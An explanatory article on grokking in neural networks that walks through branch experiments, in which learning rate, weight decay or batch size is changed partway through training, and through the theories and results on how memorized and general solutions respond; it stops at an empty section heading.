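# Changing learning rate, weight decay or batch size mid-training to test what a neural network has learned

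## What does it mean to test a network by changing its training partway?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the outputs match the answers in a set of training examples. Once they match, the weights may encode the examples one by one or compute a rule that also works on new examples. Researchers usually separate the two cases by measuring accuracy on test examples kept out of training. Another possible approach is to change a training setting partway through (the learning rate, weight decay or batch size) and compare the result with what would have happened without the change.

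Test accuracy alone can mislead. For example, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add two numbers modulo 113, which means finding the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100 percent. Accuracy on the test pairs stayed low for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data), then climbed to nearly 100 percent at around epoch 10,000.

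*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported this kind of delayed rise and named it. In its most striking example, a network learning division modulo 97 fitted its training data almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps, showed very little sign of generalizing before step 100,000, and needed close to a million steps to do as well on unseen equations. The plateau is the period after the network has fitted the training data and before test accuracy rises above chance.

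At epoch 5,000 of the addition run, the network has already learned part of a general rule for addition, though test accuracy is still poor and training accuracy is perfect. Test accuracy alone doesn't reveal this partial progress. Nanda and colleagues detected it by first working out from the finished network's weights that it adds numbers by placing them on a circle and rotating, using five particular frequencies. They then went back through the run and measured how much of the output came from those frequencies. The network memorized the training pairs until about epoch 1,400, then built the rotation mechanism between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 while test loss stayed flat. Test accuracy jumped only after that, as the network shed what it had memorized.

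That measurement required knowing the rule in advance and doing a lot of manual work on one small network. A test that required neither would be useful.

### One step of training

A simple version of the training step shows all three settings at once:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\lambda\,\theta_t - \eta\, g_t, \qquad g_t = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla \ell_i(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is all the weights at step $t$, and $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, which is large when the network's answer is bad. The gradient $\nabla \ell_i$ points in the direction that increases this loss fastest, so subtracting it from the weights improves the answer.

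- The **learning rate** $\eta$ multiplies the whole step.
- The **weight decay** $\lambda$ pulls every weight toward zero in proportion to its size.
- The **batch size** $B$ is the number of examples that contribute to one step. A small batch gives a noisier estimate of the gradient over the full training set.

In the addition run, $\eta$ was 0.001 and $\lambda$ was 1, so decay removed 0.1 percent of each weight per step. Decay alone would have cut the weights to about 37 percent of their original size in 1,000 steps. The batch was the entire training set, so the gradient had no sampling noise.

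Most grokking experiments use AdamW, which replaces $g_t$ with a running average of past gradients, divided by the square root of a running average of their squares. This gives each weight its own step size. These averages are the optimizer state, and they carry over from step to step along with the weights. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, introduced AdamW to keep decay out of this division. In the older method, which adds a penalty on large weights to the loss, the division weakens the pull toward zero on weights that tend to have large gradients. "More weight decay" can therefore mean different things in different code. In PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw*, the decay term is $\eta\lambda\theta$, as in the rule above, so halving the learning rate also halves the decay.

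### Memorized and general solutions

A memorized solution is a set of weights that fits the training examples one by one but does poorly on new examples from the same task. A general solution computes a rule or features that also work on new examples.

*Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) uses a task in which the difference between memorizing and generalizing is visible in the weights. Each input is a string of thirty 1s and 0s, and the correct answer depends only on whether the first three digits contain an odd number of 1s. While the network was memorizing its 1,200 training strings, it had large weights spread across all thirty digits. By the time it generalized, the weights on the 27 irrelevant digits had shrunk to almost zero. Most weights changed smoothly, but test loss fell suddenly when weight decay removed the last connections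 to the irrelevant digits.

A network can also hold both solutions at once. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition after replacing 35 percent of the training answers with random ones, which no rule could predict. Without weight decay or other regularization, a network scored close to 100 percent on both the training set, false answers included, and the test set. They then ranked its neurons by how periodic their weights were, since periodic weights indicate the general solution in this task, and deleted them one after another. Deleting the least periodic neurons destroyed the memory of the false answers but left test accuracy high, while deleting the most periodic ones did the reverse.

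A network can also partly memorize and partly generalize when its training data contains no false answers. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) chose a training set size at which they expected neither the memorizing nor the generalizing solution to dominate. The network's test accuracy rose late and leveled off at 83 percent. A useful test of such networks would have to estimate how much of each solution is present, rather than classify the network as one or the other.

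### The branch experiment

The cleanest way to change a setting partway is to split the run in two:

1. Train the network to some step $t_0$ and save everything: the weights, the optimizer state, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data order.
2. Load the saved state into two copies.
3. Change one setting in one copy, the branch. Leave the other copy, the control, as it was.
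4. Train both copies on the same batches in the same order.
5. Measure the same outcome in both and subtract.

The change can be sustained, which means that it lasts until training ends, or it can be a pulse, which lasts a fixed number of steps before the old value returns. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, follow this protocol with pulses of weight decay. If $Y$ is the outcome, the response is

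$$R(t_0) = Y_{\text{branch}}(t_0) - Y_{\text{control}}$$

In a hypothetical example, let $Y$ be the step at which test accuracy first reaches 90 percent, and suppose the control reaches it at step 10,000. A branch that raises weight decay from 1 to 1.5 at step 3,000, and keeps it there, reaches 90 percent at step 8,200. Its response is 8,200 − 10,000 = −1,800 steps, so the change made the network generalize earlier. A second branch makes the same change at step 7,000 and reaches 90 percent at step 9,400, a response of −600 steps.

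The early branch's response was three times as large, but that branch had 7,000 steps of the control's schedule left, while the late one had only 3,000. As shares of the time left, the responses are 26 and 20 percent, a small difference that doesn't show the network was three times as sensitive at step 3,000. Pulses of equal length remove part of this problem because every branch then trains under the changed setting for the same number of steps. Chance can also affect the results. If extra controls with different data orders reached 90 percent anywhere between steps 9,500 and 10,500, the −600 would be weak evidence that the change had any effect.

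The bookkeeping in step 1 guards against less obvious errors. If the experimenter reloads only the weights, AdamW's averages restart from zero, and a comparison with the original, uninterrupted run mixes the effect of that reset with the effect of the new setting. An old log is not always a safe control either, because identical random seeds do not guarantee identical results across software releases or hardware platforms, according to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026). Rerunning the control alongside the branch takes little extra effort and guards against such differences.

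### What the comparison isolates

The two copies share every step up to the split, so the changed setting is the only systematic cause of a later difference between them. Separate runs can also differ because they started from different random weights. Lin and Wang trained 1,000 networks on a parity task with the same settings but different random starting weights, and only 177 reached 95 percent test accuracy by the end. Anyone who compared one run at high weight decay with one at low weight decay on that task could easily mistake a difference caused by the starting weights for an effect of weight decay.

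Averaging over many runs accounts for chance differences between them. Power and colleagues compared whole runs in this way and found that weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalize, compared with most other changes they tried. This is good evidence that decay matters. But a run with strong decay from the first step has different weights at step 5,000 from a run with weak decay, so comparing them cannot isolate what decay does to a network in a given state. Branching from a single checkpoint can, because the branches start with the same weights.

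The branch measures the total effect of changing a setting, and each setting affects training in several ways. Lowering the learning rate $\eta$ also weakens weight decay, unless the experimenter raises the decay coefficient $\lambda$ to keep $\eta\lambda$ constant. More decay reduces the weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), which can change the effective learning rate, a measure of how far a step moves the function the network computes. A larger batch reduces gradient noise and, for a fixed number of epochs, the number of steps.

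Holding one of these quantities fixed helps only to a limited extent. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) describes a different intervention on grokking networks and repeats it with the weight norm held constant.

Even then, altered gradient flow and shifts in AdamW's running averages are possible side effects that the study did not measure, so it uses "interventional" where earlier versions used "causal".

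### How far apart two copies end up

The outcome $Y$ need not be a time. It can be final test accuracy, or a measure of whether the two copies reached the same region of weight space. The usual measure for this is the loss barrier, the rise in loss along the straight line between two sets of weights. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) gives the standard definition, due to Entezari and colleagues. With $s$ for the position along the line and $L$ for the loss, it is

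$$B(\theta_a,\theta_b) = \max_{0\le s\le 1}\Big[L\big(s\theta_a+(1-s)\theta_b\big) - \big(sL(\theta_a)+(1-s)L(\theta_b)\big)\Big]$$

The barrier between two networks is the largest amount by which the loss of any blend of their weights exceeds a linear interpolation of their two losses in the same proportion. When the barrier is close to zero, the two networks are linearly connected.

*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) uses a slightly different version, which measures error above the average of the two ends. The two versions give different results when the losses at the ends differ. If the loss climbs steadily from 0 at one end to 1 at the other, the formula above gives a barrier of 0, but subtracting the average gives 0.5.

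Frankle and colleagues split image classifiers into two copies at various training steps and trained each copy on a different random data order. Copies split at the start mostly had a high barrier between them by the end of training. Copies of ResNet-20, a small image network, ended up linearly connected if they were split after the first 3 percent of training, and copies of the larger ResNet-50 did if they were split after the first 20 percent. Copies split later have less time to drift apart, so the researchers repeated the test on two of the smaller networks with a full-length training run after every split, and they got the same result.

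A barrier is weak evidence about the kind of solution at either end. Reordering the neurons in a layer moves the weights but leaves the function unchanged, so two networks that compute the same rule can have a high barrier between them. A memorized solution and a general one can also, in principle, have no barrier between them, because the formula subtracts the losses at the two ends.

### Three claims

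A mid-training change can support three claims, each harder to establish than the one before.

1. **The change affects the outcome.** This takes a response larger than the spread among repeated controls.
2. **The response depends on the network's state at the time of the change.** This takes the same change at different points, with different responses that dose and remaining time do not explain.
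3. **The response identifies the kind of solution.** This takes networks whose solutions are known by some other means, and responses that sort them correctly.

Only the third claim would make the method a test of what a network has learned, so the evidence has to support it. That claim is much stronger than the second, because a network's sensitivity can change during training for reasons unrelated to memorization. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of copies of a network on identical batches after slightly disturbing the weights of one copy. Early in training, disturbing a single weight was enough to make the copies reach different solutions, but later it was not. More pre-training made some language models less stable, so the trend was not uniform.

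In a grokking run, later checkpoints have trained longer and are also closer to the general solution, so either could explain why their response to a change in training differs from that of earlier checkpoints. Separating the two requires networks that have trained for the same time but learned different solutions. For the addition run, a successful test would have to distinguish the network at epoch 5,000 from the same network at epoch 1,000, when it had only memorized, and from a network trained for 5,000 epochs on random answers, where there was no rule to find.

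## Why might memorized and general solutions respond differently to the same change?

Two networks that both fit their training data will respond differently to a change in learning rate, weight decay or batch size only if the change acts on a difference between them. In theories of grokking, these differences are mostly in the size of the weights each solution needs, and in how the weights can move so that answers change on new examples but not on the training data. The theories' predictions rest on simple arithmetic about how each setting moves the weights once a network has fitted its training data.

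### How fast decay shrinks the weights

Under AdamW, decay alone moves a weight that gets no gradient, so the weight follows

$$\theta_t = (1-\eta\lambda)^t\,\theta_0 \approx e^{-\eta\lambda t}\,\theta_0$$

Weight decay shrinks an idle weight to about 37 percent of its size in $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. This shrinkage time is 1,000 steps in Nanda and colleagues' addition run. A much shorter pulse has little effect through shrinkage alone. For example, doubling the decay for 100 steps makes an idle weight only about 10 percent smaller than it would otherwise be.

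Whole networks shrink more slowly, because most of their weights still get gradients. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) tracked the squared weight norm of small transformers between memorizing and generalizing. It fell at about a quarter of $2\eta\lambda$, the rate for plain gradient descent with tiny gradients. This is probably because AdamW divides each gradient by its recent size, so the updates stay large even when the gradients are small, and the updates add to the norm. Decay and updates eventually balance at a squared norm roughly proportional to $\eta/\lambda$.

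Weight decay can act at a different speed when code adds it to the loss instead of applying it directly to the weights. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derived the difference exactly for linear models trained with momentum, which carries a fraction $\beta$ of each step over into the next. Decay added to the loss passes through the momentum, which makes idle weights shrink $1/(1-\beta)$ times faster. At the common value $\beta = 0.9$ that is ten times faster, so two experiments with the same nominal decay pulse could shrink these weights by very different amounts.

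### The effective learning rate

Many networks contain normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network to a standard size. Multiplying all the weights $\theta$ that feed into such a layer by any positive number $\alpha$ leaves its output $f$ unchanged, so $f(\alpha\theta) = f(\theta)$. This property is called scale invariance. The output depends only on the direction of the weight vector, and a step of fixed length changes that direction less when the vector is long.

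To see how much less, differentiate both sides of $f(\alpha\theta) = f(\theta)$ with respect to $\theta$. This gives $\alpha\nabla f(\alpha\theta) = \nabla f(\theta)$, so the gradient is half as large when the weights are twice as large. If $u = \theta/\|\theta\|$ is the direction of the weights, then $\nabla f(\theta) = \nabla f(u)/\|\theta\|$. The length of a gradient step relative to the length of the weights is therefore

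$$\frac{\eta\,\|\nabla f(\theta)\|}{\|\theta\|} = \frac{\eta}{\|\theta\|^2}\,\|\nabla f(u)\|$$

For gradient descent, the effective learning rate is $\eta/\|\theta\|^2$. Adam-type optimizers divide out the size of the gradient, which removes one factor of the norm and leaves $\eta/\|\theta\|$. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) gives both formulas, which are exact only for fully scale-invariant functions. In networks that are only partly scale-invariant, large weights are still associated with weaker responses to gradient updates.

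If extra weight decay halves the weight norm, the effective learning rate doubles under Adam and quadruples under gradient descent, even at the same learning rate setting. A network's response to extra decay may therefore be a response to larger effective steps, which re-warming experiments produce deliberately.

The effect of a change also depends on how long it lasts. At the balance described above, the norm is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$, so the effective learning rate of a scale-invariant network under AdamW is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. Multiplying the learning rate by four immediately quadruples the effective rate, which then falls to twice its original value as the norm grows. Multiplying the decay by four barely changes the effective rate at first but eventually doubles it too. A short decay pulse and a sustained change in decay can therefore act through different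 mechanisms.

### Gradient noise and the curvature limit

Suppose the gradients of single training examples scatter around their mean with variance $\sigma^2$. Averaging over a batch of $B$ examples cuts the variance to $\sigma^2/B$, and each step multiplies the gradient by $\eta$, so one step adds a variance of $\eta^2\sigma^2/B$ to the weights. Covering the same distance along the mean gradient takes a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta$. The noise that builds up over that distance is proportional to

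$$\frac{1}{\eta}\cdot\frac{\eta^2\sigma^2}{B} = \frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{B}$$

Doubling the learning rate has the same effect on the noise as halving the batch size. This rule holds for plain gradient descent with batches much smaller than the training set. It is only approximate for AdamW, which rescales the noise along with the gradient.

The variance $\sigma^2$ also depends on the network's state. When a network predicts every training answer with near certainty, the single-example gradients are all close to zero, so there is little noise for a change in batch size to affect.

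A learning rate can also be too high for the region the network is in. Near a minimum, the loss along one direction looks like $\tfrac12 h x^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the minimum and $h$ is the curvature. A gradient step turns $x$ into $(1-\eta h)x$, which gets smaller only if

$$\eta < \frac{2}{h}$$

With a curvature $h$ of 100, the learning rate limit is 0.02. At a learning rate of 0.015, each step overshoots the minimum and lands half as far away on the other side, so the weights settle. At 0.03, each step doubles the distance from the minimum. A weight decay penalty adds $\lambda$ to the curvature, and in Kim's analysis, momentum $\beta$ raises the limit to $2(1+\beta)/(h+\lambda)$.

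Curvature is an unreliable sign of whether a solution is memorized or general. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026) cite several earlier results in which flat solutions did poorly on test data and sharply curved ones did well. If memorized solutions always had high curvature and general ones low, changing the learning rate would directly test which kind a network had learned. With curvatures of, say, 100 and 20, a learning rate of 0.05 would throw the network out of a memorized solution and leave it in a general one. Because the link is unreliable, instability at a given learning rate is evidence only of the network's curvature.

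### Circuit efficiency

The best-tested account of why weight decay should affect the two solutions differently comes from Varma and colleagues. They suppose that a network can learn both a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit, where a circuit is a mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into answers. Once a circuit gives the right answers, making them more confident can still lower the loss, but this takes larger weights, which weight decay opposes. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same confidence with a smaller weight norm, and training with weight decay gradually shifts weight toward the more efficient circuit.

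The cost of a lookup table grows with every example it has to store, while a rule that already covers the new examples needs no extra weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorizing costs 1 unit of norm per example and the rule costs 500 units in total:

- With 200 training examples, the lookup costs 200 and the rule 500, so decay favors the lookup.
- With 500 examples the costs are equal. This is the critical dataset size.
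- With 3,000 examples, the lookup costs 3,000 and the rule still costs 500, so decay favors the rule.

Above the critical dataset size, grokking occurs if the network learns the memorized solution faster than the general one. It memorizes first, then switches to the more efficient general solution as that slowly forms.

Varma and colleagues measured the norm each kind of solution needs by training some networks on random answers, which they could only memorize, and others on enough data that almost all of the output came from the known rule. The norm needed for a given level of confidence rose with dataset size in the memorizing networks and stayed flat in the generalizing ones. Results varied a lot between random starts, though, and at the extremes memorizing could be more efficient.

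The strength of weight decay doesn't affect which circuit has the smaller penalty, because doubling the decay doubles the penalty on both. The theory therefore predicts that any decay above zero eventually favors the same solution, and that stronger decay only makes this happen sooner. To test this, the researchers took networks that had generalized and continued training them on part of the data. Test accuracy collapsed to near zero below a certain dataset size, and that size was practically the same for every decay strength they tried.

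In a branch experiment, more weight decay should make a network that has memorized 3,000 examples generalize sooner, but a network that has memorized 200 should continue to rely on memorization. A network that has already learned the rule from 3,000 examples should keep its high test accuracy. So a lack of response could mean that the network has generalized, or that it has memorized a dataset too small for weight decay to favor the rule.

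Counting examples isn't enough to tell which case applies. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on half of all additions modulo 97. It grokked when they split the data randomly. When they kept each sum and its mirror image, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, on the same side of the split and changed nothing else, test accuracy stayed low in all ten repeats with different seeds and splits. Mirrored sums carry much the same information, so the new training set held far fewer distinct facts than examples. Grokking gradually returned as they lowered the share of mirrored pairs kept together from 100 toward 70 percent.

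That result fits the efficiency account if one counts distinct facts, but Tian and colleagues explain it geometrically. They argue that the network and the data determine which weights fit the training set and which also fit the test set, while learning rate and weight decay affect only the path between these two sets of weights. Under either explanation, the data can prevent a network that has memorized its training set from responding to a change of any size.

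### Fast fitting, then slow shrinking

Varma and colleagues compare where training ends up. A second group of theories describes how it gets there. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved that training with very weak decay splits into two phases. The weights first move almost as they would without decay, until they reach the set of solutions that fit the data. Then, after a time of about $1/\lambda$, they drift along this set in the direction that reduces their norm. (The time here is continuous; one step of gradient descent counts as $\eta$, so this is again about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps.)

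For example, suppose a network with two weights outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the true rule is $y = x_1$. The only training example is the input (1, 0) with answer 1. Because the second input is zero, this example gives no information about $w_2$.

The weights start at $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 3$, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.01. Within about 50 steps, the network fits its training data and $w_1$ is close to 0.99, just short of 1 because of the decay. On the new input (1, 1), however, the network's output is about 3.8, when the correct output is 1. After that, $w_1$ barely changes, but $w_2$ keeps shrinking by 0.1 percent per step, so the output falls to about 2.1 by step 1,000 and 1.01 by step 5,000.

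A memorized copy with weights (0.99, 3) and a general copy with weights (0.99, 0) respond differently to a pulse of ten times the decay for 100 steps. The memorized copy's answer on (1, 1) ends at 2.0, compared with 3.7 in its control, a response of −1.7. The general copy's answer ends at 0.91, compared with 0.99 in its control, a response of −0.08. This is the hoped-for result, and it occurs because only the memorized copy has a large weight that the training data do not constrain.

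Other changes to the same network are less useful:

- **Removing the decay.** In the memorized copy $w_2$ stays at 3, and in the general copy it stays at 0. Both solutions remain where they are.
- **Raising the learning rate above the curvature limit**, which is about 1.98 here. Both copies have the same curvature, so both become unstable.

Kim proved for linear models in general that weight components which the training data don't constrain, but which affect predictions on new inputs, shrink only because of weight decay. Without decay they stop changing, after a short delay if the optimizer uses momentum. An experimenter who turns off decay and sees no change in test accuracy has therefore learned little about which kind of solution the network holds. The effect would show only in comparison with a control run that keeps weight decay and goes on to generalize, because the control's test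 accuracy is the one that changes.

Real classifiers may not freeze completely. Boursier and colleagues' theorem excludes classification problems that the network can solve perfectly, because without weight decay the weights then grow without limit. Modular addition trained with the usual classification loss is such a problem. Tian and colleagues point out that a correctly classified example still has some loss, so the gradient keeps moving the weights after training accuracy reaches 100 percent. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that grokking sometimes happens without weight decay, which their theory does not explain, and suggest that gradient descent has some additional preference for general solutions.

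A smaller norm also doesn't guarantee better answers. If the true rule in the two-weight example were $y = x_1 + 3x_2$ instead, the starting value of $w_2$ would be correct and decay would make the network worse. Boursier and colleagues stress that their theorem is only about optimization and does not by itself imply improvement on test data, though they show such improvement in examples. In one, they trained a model on half the entries of a 20-by-20 table of numbers built from three underlying patterns. The model quickly matched the visible entries using many patterns. The slow phase then removed all but three, and the model predicted the hidden entries correctly.

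### What the theories predict about timing

Kim's formulas make the delay before generalization proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$, and a check on modular addition agreed closely. Truong and colleagues turned this into a prediction for AdamW. If $V$ is the squared weight norm, the delay is

$$T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{mem}} \approx \frac{1}{2\kappa\,\eta\lambda}\,\log\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_\star}$$

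Here $T_{\text{mem}}$ and $T_{\text{grok}}$ are the steps at which the network memorizes and generalizes, $V_{\text{mem}}$ is the squared norm at memorization, and $V_\star$ is the lower value at which test accuracy rises. The constant $\kappa$ is the slowdown under AdamW, about 0.24. With $\kappa$ and $V_\star$ fixed from one combination of settings, the formula predicted the delays of 26 other runs with an average error of 18 percent, even though the longest delay was 41 times the shortest.

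If the formula holds, doubling the weight decay at any point on the plateau halves the time left before the network generalizes. A branch made 8,000 steps before the control generalizes would do so 4,000 steps early, and one made 2,000 steps before would do so 1,000 steps early. The first branch saves four times as many steps, but both save half of the remaining time. This constant fraction is a useful baseline for branch experiments, because an experimenter would have to find a fraction that varies to show that sensitivity changes along the plateau.

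Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, derive the same timescale from a different mechanism, in which decay helps the network learn new features. Decay keeps a network from fitting its training answers exactly. In their theory, the share of a pattern in the answers that remains unfitted is

$$\frac{2\lambda}{\Lambda + 2\lambda}$$

where $\Lambda$ measures how strongly changes to the weights can move the output along that pattern (and $\lambda$ is the decay in matching units). If $\Lambda$ is 98 times $\lambda$, 2 percent remains. If $\Lambda$ is only twice $\lambda$, half remains. The leftover error keeps training going for patterns that the network represents weakly, and when those patterns belong to the true rule, the network slowly builds the features it needs.

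The theory also predicts that a network will generalize during a run only within certain ranges of learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$. If $\eta\lambda$ is too small, the network is still memorizing when the run ends. If the decay is too strong, the features can't grow enough for the network to generalize, and with even stronger decay it can't fit even the training data. A learning rate above the curvature limit makes training unstable. Pracher and colleagues trained a grid of 7,560 small networks on addition modulo 23 and found regions of this kind, with generalization times that followed $1/(\eta\lambda)$. A smaller grid of transformers gave similar results.

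Other sweeps show the same overall pattern, but the numbers differ. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026), small transformers almost never grokked at a decay below 0.0158. Between 0.1 and 2.0, roughly 90 to 100 percent did, and the time needed fell from 1,090 epochs to 83. At a decay of 10, the network's attention heads, which move information between positions in the input, became identical. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) found no grokking at zero decay, slow grokking at 0.1 and faster grokking at 0.2 to 0.3.

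*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) found weaker effects across 384 combinations of settings. Time to generalize scaled with learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$ as $\eta^{-0.50}\lambda^{-0.64}$, so doubling the weight decay cut it by 36 percent, whereas the theories above predict that the delay would halve. Part of the gap may come from the method. Kataria counted steps from the start of training, including the time to memorize, and excluded runs that had not generalized by step 150,000 from the fit. Both choices would make the effects look weaker. Kataria also conjectures that memorized solutions are stable below a weight decay of about 1. This is hard to reconcile with the transformers that grokked reliably at 0.1, and a slow run stopped early can't be distinguished from one that would never generalize.

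All these sweeps compare whole runs with fixed settings, so they can't replace branch experiments. At high learning rates, there may be no plateau to branch from. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), networks trained with a learning rate of 0.003 or more grokked in under 1,000 steps, and memorization overlapped with generalization.

Even a perfect match to the $1/(\eta\lambda)$ law would not show what the network is learning. The two-weight network follows the law, and Pracher and colleagues note that linear models with fixed features do too. Experiments that clamp the weight norm come closer to testing the mechanism.

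### Predictions side by side

The theories are weakest on batch size. Kim and Pracher and colleagues assume that every step uses the full training set, so their theories leave out gradient noise. Boursier and colleagues cite Li, Wang and Arora, who analyzed how this noise pushes the weights along the set of solutions that fit the training data once the loss has reached zero. A smaller batch should strengthen that push, but whether the push leads to a general solution depends on the network and the task.

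The table applies each account to a network that has memorized its training data and is on the plateau. None of the accounts gives a reason to expect much change in test accuracy for a network that has already generalized, as long as it can still fit the training data under the new settings.

| Account | Learning rate raised | Learning rate lowered | Weight decay raised | Weight decay lowered | Batch size changed |
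|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit efficiency (Varma and colleagues) | No prediction | No prediction | Generalizes sooner above the critical dataset size; stays memorized below it | Same solution wins, but later; zero decay not covered | No prediction |
| Slow norm reduction (Boursier and colleagues, Kim) | Fewer steps to generalize, up to the curvature limit | More steps to generalize | Faster drift to a smaller norm | Slower drift; none at zero | No prediction |
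| Feature growth from leftover error (Pracher and colleagues) | Generalizes sooner; unstable above the curvature limit | Generalizes later, perhaps not before the run ends | Generalizes sooner; too much prevents generalizing, then fitting | Generalizes later, perhaps not before the run ends | No prediction |
| Geometry of fitting solutions (Tian and colleagues) | New path through the same solutions | New path through the same solutions | New path through the same solutions | New path through the same solutions | New path through the same solutions |
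| Curvature and noise alone | Leaves sharply curved solutions; more noise | Can settle in sharper solutions; less noise | Effective learning rate rises as the norm falls | Effective learning rate falls as the norm grows | Larger batch, less noise; smaller batch, more |

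## What happens when weight decay or weight size is changed after a network has memorized its data?

According to several theories of grokking, a network leaves its memorized solution because weight decay slowly shrinks the weights. If they are right, stopping the shrinkage just after memorization should keep the network from generalizing. An experimenter can stop the shrinkage by setting weight decay to zero, or by leaving decay on and rescaling the weights after every step to keep their norm constant.

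### Stopping the shrinkage at memorization

Truong and colleagues tried both on the kind of small transformer they had used to test their delay formula. It learned addition modulo 97 from 40 percent of all pairs, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Left alone, it memorized the training pairs after roughly 200 steps and generalized between steps 2,000 and 4,000. The changes began when training accuracy reached 99 percent and lasted until step 30,000:

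- **Decay removed.** The norm then grew instead of shrinking. None of three runs generalized.
- **Norm frozen.** After every step, the researchers multiplied all the weights by whatever factor brought the norm back to its value at memorization. None of three runs generalized.

Test accuracy stayed at chance to the end in all six changed runs, while all three controls generalized. If the changes made no difference and only three of the nine runs were going to generalize, the chance that those three would all be controls is 1 in 84. This is fair evidence, even with so few runs, for the weakest of the three claims, that the change affects the outcome. All six changed runs branched off at the same stage of training, so they can't show whether the response depends on the network's state.

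The direction of the weights mattered too. Truong and colleagues tracked the angle between the current weight vector and the weight vector at memorization. This angle was about 47 degrees when test accuracy rose in the runs that generalized, but it leveled off near 12 degrees in the six stuck runs.

In three further runs, they multiplied every weight by 0.9 once, at memorization, and then let training continue as usual. This cuts the squared norm by 19 percent. According to their own formula, generalization should then come earlier by

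$$\frac{\log(1/0.81)}{2\kappa\,\eta\lambda} = \frac{0.21}{2 \times 0.24 \times 0.001} \approx 440 \text{ steps}$$

Instead, the median run generalized 80 steps later than its control, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 353 steps earlier to 419 steps later. Three pairs of runs are too few to refute the formula, but the result fits the researchers' explanation that a uniform cut shortens the weight vector without changing its direction.

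### Prevention or delay?

A network that hasn't generalized by step 30,000 might do so at step 40,000, or never. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* by holding the norm at several levels instead of one. Three of the four authors had also worked on the freezing experiment, so the two studies are not independent.

They first let networks train freely and recorded the weight norm when test accuracy reached 90 percent. For addition modulo 59 with a weight decay of 1, the norm was always close to 55, whether the training set held 30 or 65 percent of the pairs. It therefore seemed that the norm had to fall to about 55 before the network could generalize.

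To test this, they clamped the weight norm at a chosen multiple $\rho$ of its usual value at generalization. They did this by rescaling all the weights after every step, starting at some step after memorization. Each clamped run was identical to its control until clamping began, and it kept its optimizer state from that point. The network had a single hidden layer and no normalization. The table gives the median number of steps to generalize over 16 random seeds, with a limit of 30,000 steps.

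| Norm held at | Learning rate 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 × usual (46.4) | 1,492 | 916 | 697 | 587 |
| 1.00 × usual (54.6) | 4,077 | 2,891 | 1,961 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 × usual (62.8) | 13,426 | 12,317 | 10,221 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 × usual (71.0) | 27,925 | 23,168 | 19,501 | 16,893 |

Every network in the first three rows generalized at whatever norm the clamp imposed. A norm of 55 is therefore just where the weights usually are by the time a freely trained network generalizes, not a threshold. In the last row, a few networks in two of the columns had still not generalized at step 30,000, so those two medians are slightly too low.

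At the standard learning rate, the results in the last row would have been different if training had stopped at 20,000 steps. The researchers had used that limit in an earlier report and concluded that a high norm prevents generalization. With 10,000 more steps, at least 12 of the 16 networks generalized.

### The delay law and its limits

The time to generalize grew exponentially with the norm:

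$$T_{\text{grok}} \propto e^{\alpha\rho}, \qquad \alpha \approx 7.6$$

Each extra 10 percent of norm multiplies the time by $e^{0.76}$, or about 2.1. In a finer sweep, this formula fitted nine clamp levels from 0.85 to 1.25, over which the time grew about thirtyfold. At 1.30 the networks needed about 30 percent less time than the formula predicts. Repeating the experiment with moduli from 41 to 71 gave exponents between 7.1 and 7.9.

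The law also fails at low norms. With a modulus of 31, networks held at 0.85 of the usual norm memorized their training pairs but did not generalize in time, perhaps because the rule needs a minimum norm. Truong and colleagues fitted the exponential to their data and leave its derivation to future work. They also leave open whether a norm far above 1.30 would prevent generalization.

The frozen networks in the earlier experiment were in that untested range. Their norm stayed at about 109, whereas the same kind of network generalized at about 50 when its norm was not frozen. If something like the delay law applies in that range, a network held at more than twice its usual norm could need far more than 30,000 steps to generalize. None of the three frozen networks generalized, but this shows only that freezing the norm causes a long delay, not that it prevents generalization. The same doubt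 applies to the runs without weight decay.

### Does the norm matter, or the decay?

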